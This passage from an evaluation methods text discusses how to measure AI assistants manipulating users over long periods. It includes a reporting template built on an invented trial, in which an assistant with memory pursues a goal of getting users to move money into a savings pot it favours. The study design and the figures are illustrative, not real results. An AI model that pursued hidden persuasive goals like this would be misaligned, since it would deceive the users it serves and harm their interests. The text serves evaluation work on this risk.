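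Under a definition based on outcomes, cumulative risk is more relevant than a count of manipulative sentences, because the harm may come from the two-hundredth conversation. Akbulut and colleagues object that, before a model is released, evaluators can reliably observe only its behaviour, and that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. Both are good reasons to measure attempts as well as outcomes, but neither determines how long an evaluation should last. Until a regulator or company sets that period, evaluators have to choose it and report that the choice was theirs.

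### A reporting template

The entries below describe an invented trial that starts with 3,000 people in each of two groups. The percentages are shares of everyone who started.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Act | Moving at least £10 of study earnings to a savings pot the assistant favours |
| Assistant | One frozen version, with memory of earlier conversations |
| Comparison | The same assistant with no persuasive goal |
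| Participants | UK adults who already used an assistant every week |
| Attempts | 50 assigned to random moments in 250 conversations; 46 made on average |
| Gave way after 30, 90 and 250 conversations | 3%, 6% and 10% with the goal; 2%, 4% and 7% without it |
| Extra risk, with 95% confidence interval | 1 point (0.2 to 1.8), 2 points (0.9 to 3.1), 3 points (1.6 to 4.4) |
| Quit the assistant but stayed in the study | 22% with the goal, 15% without it |
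| Lost from the study | 5% of each group |
| Extra risk after 250 conversations, assuming nothing about people lost | Between −2 and 8 points |
| Moved the money back by the end | 4% with the goal, 2% without it |
| Forecast for 2,500 conversations with the goal | 28% to 96% for hazard shapes from 0.5 to 1.5; 10% if nobody else gives way |
| Welfare | Attempts ended early for 31 people; everyone reachable received an explanation |
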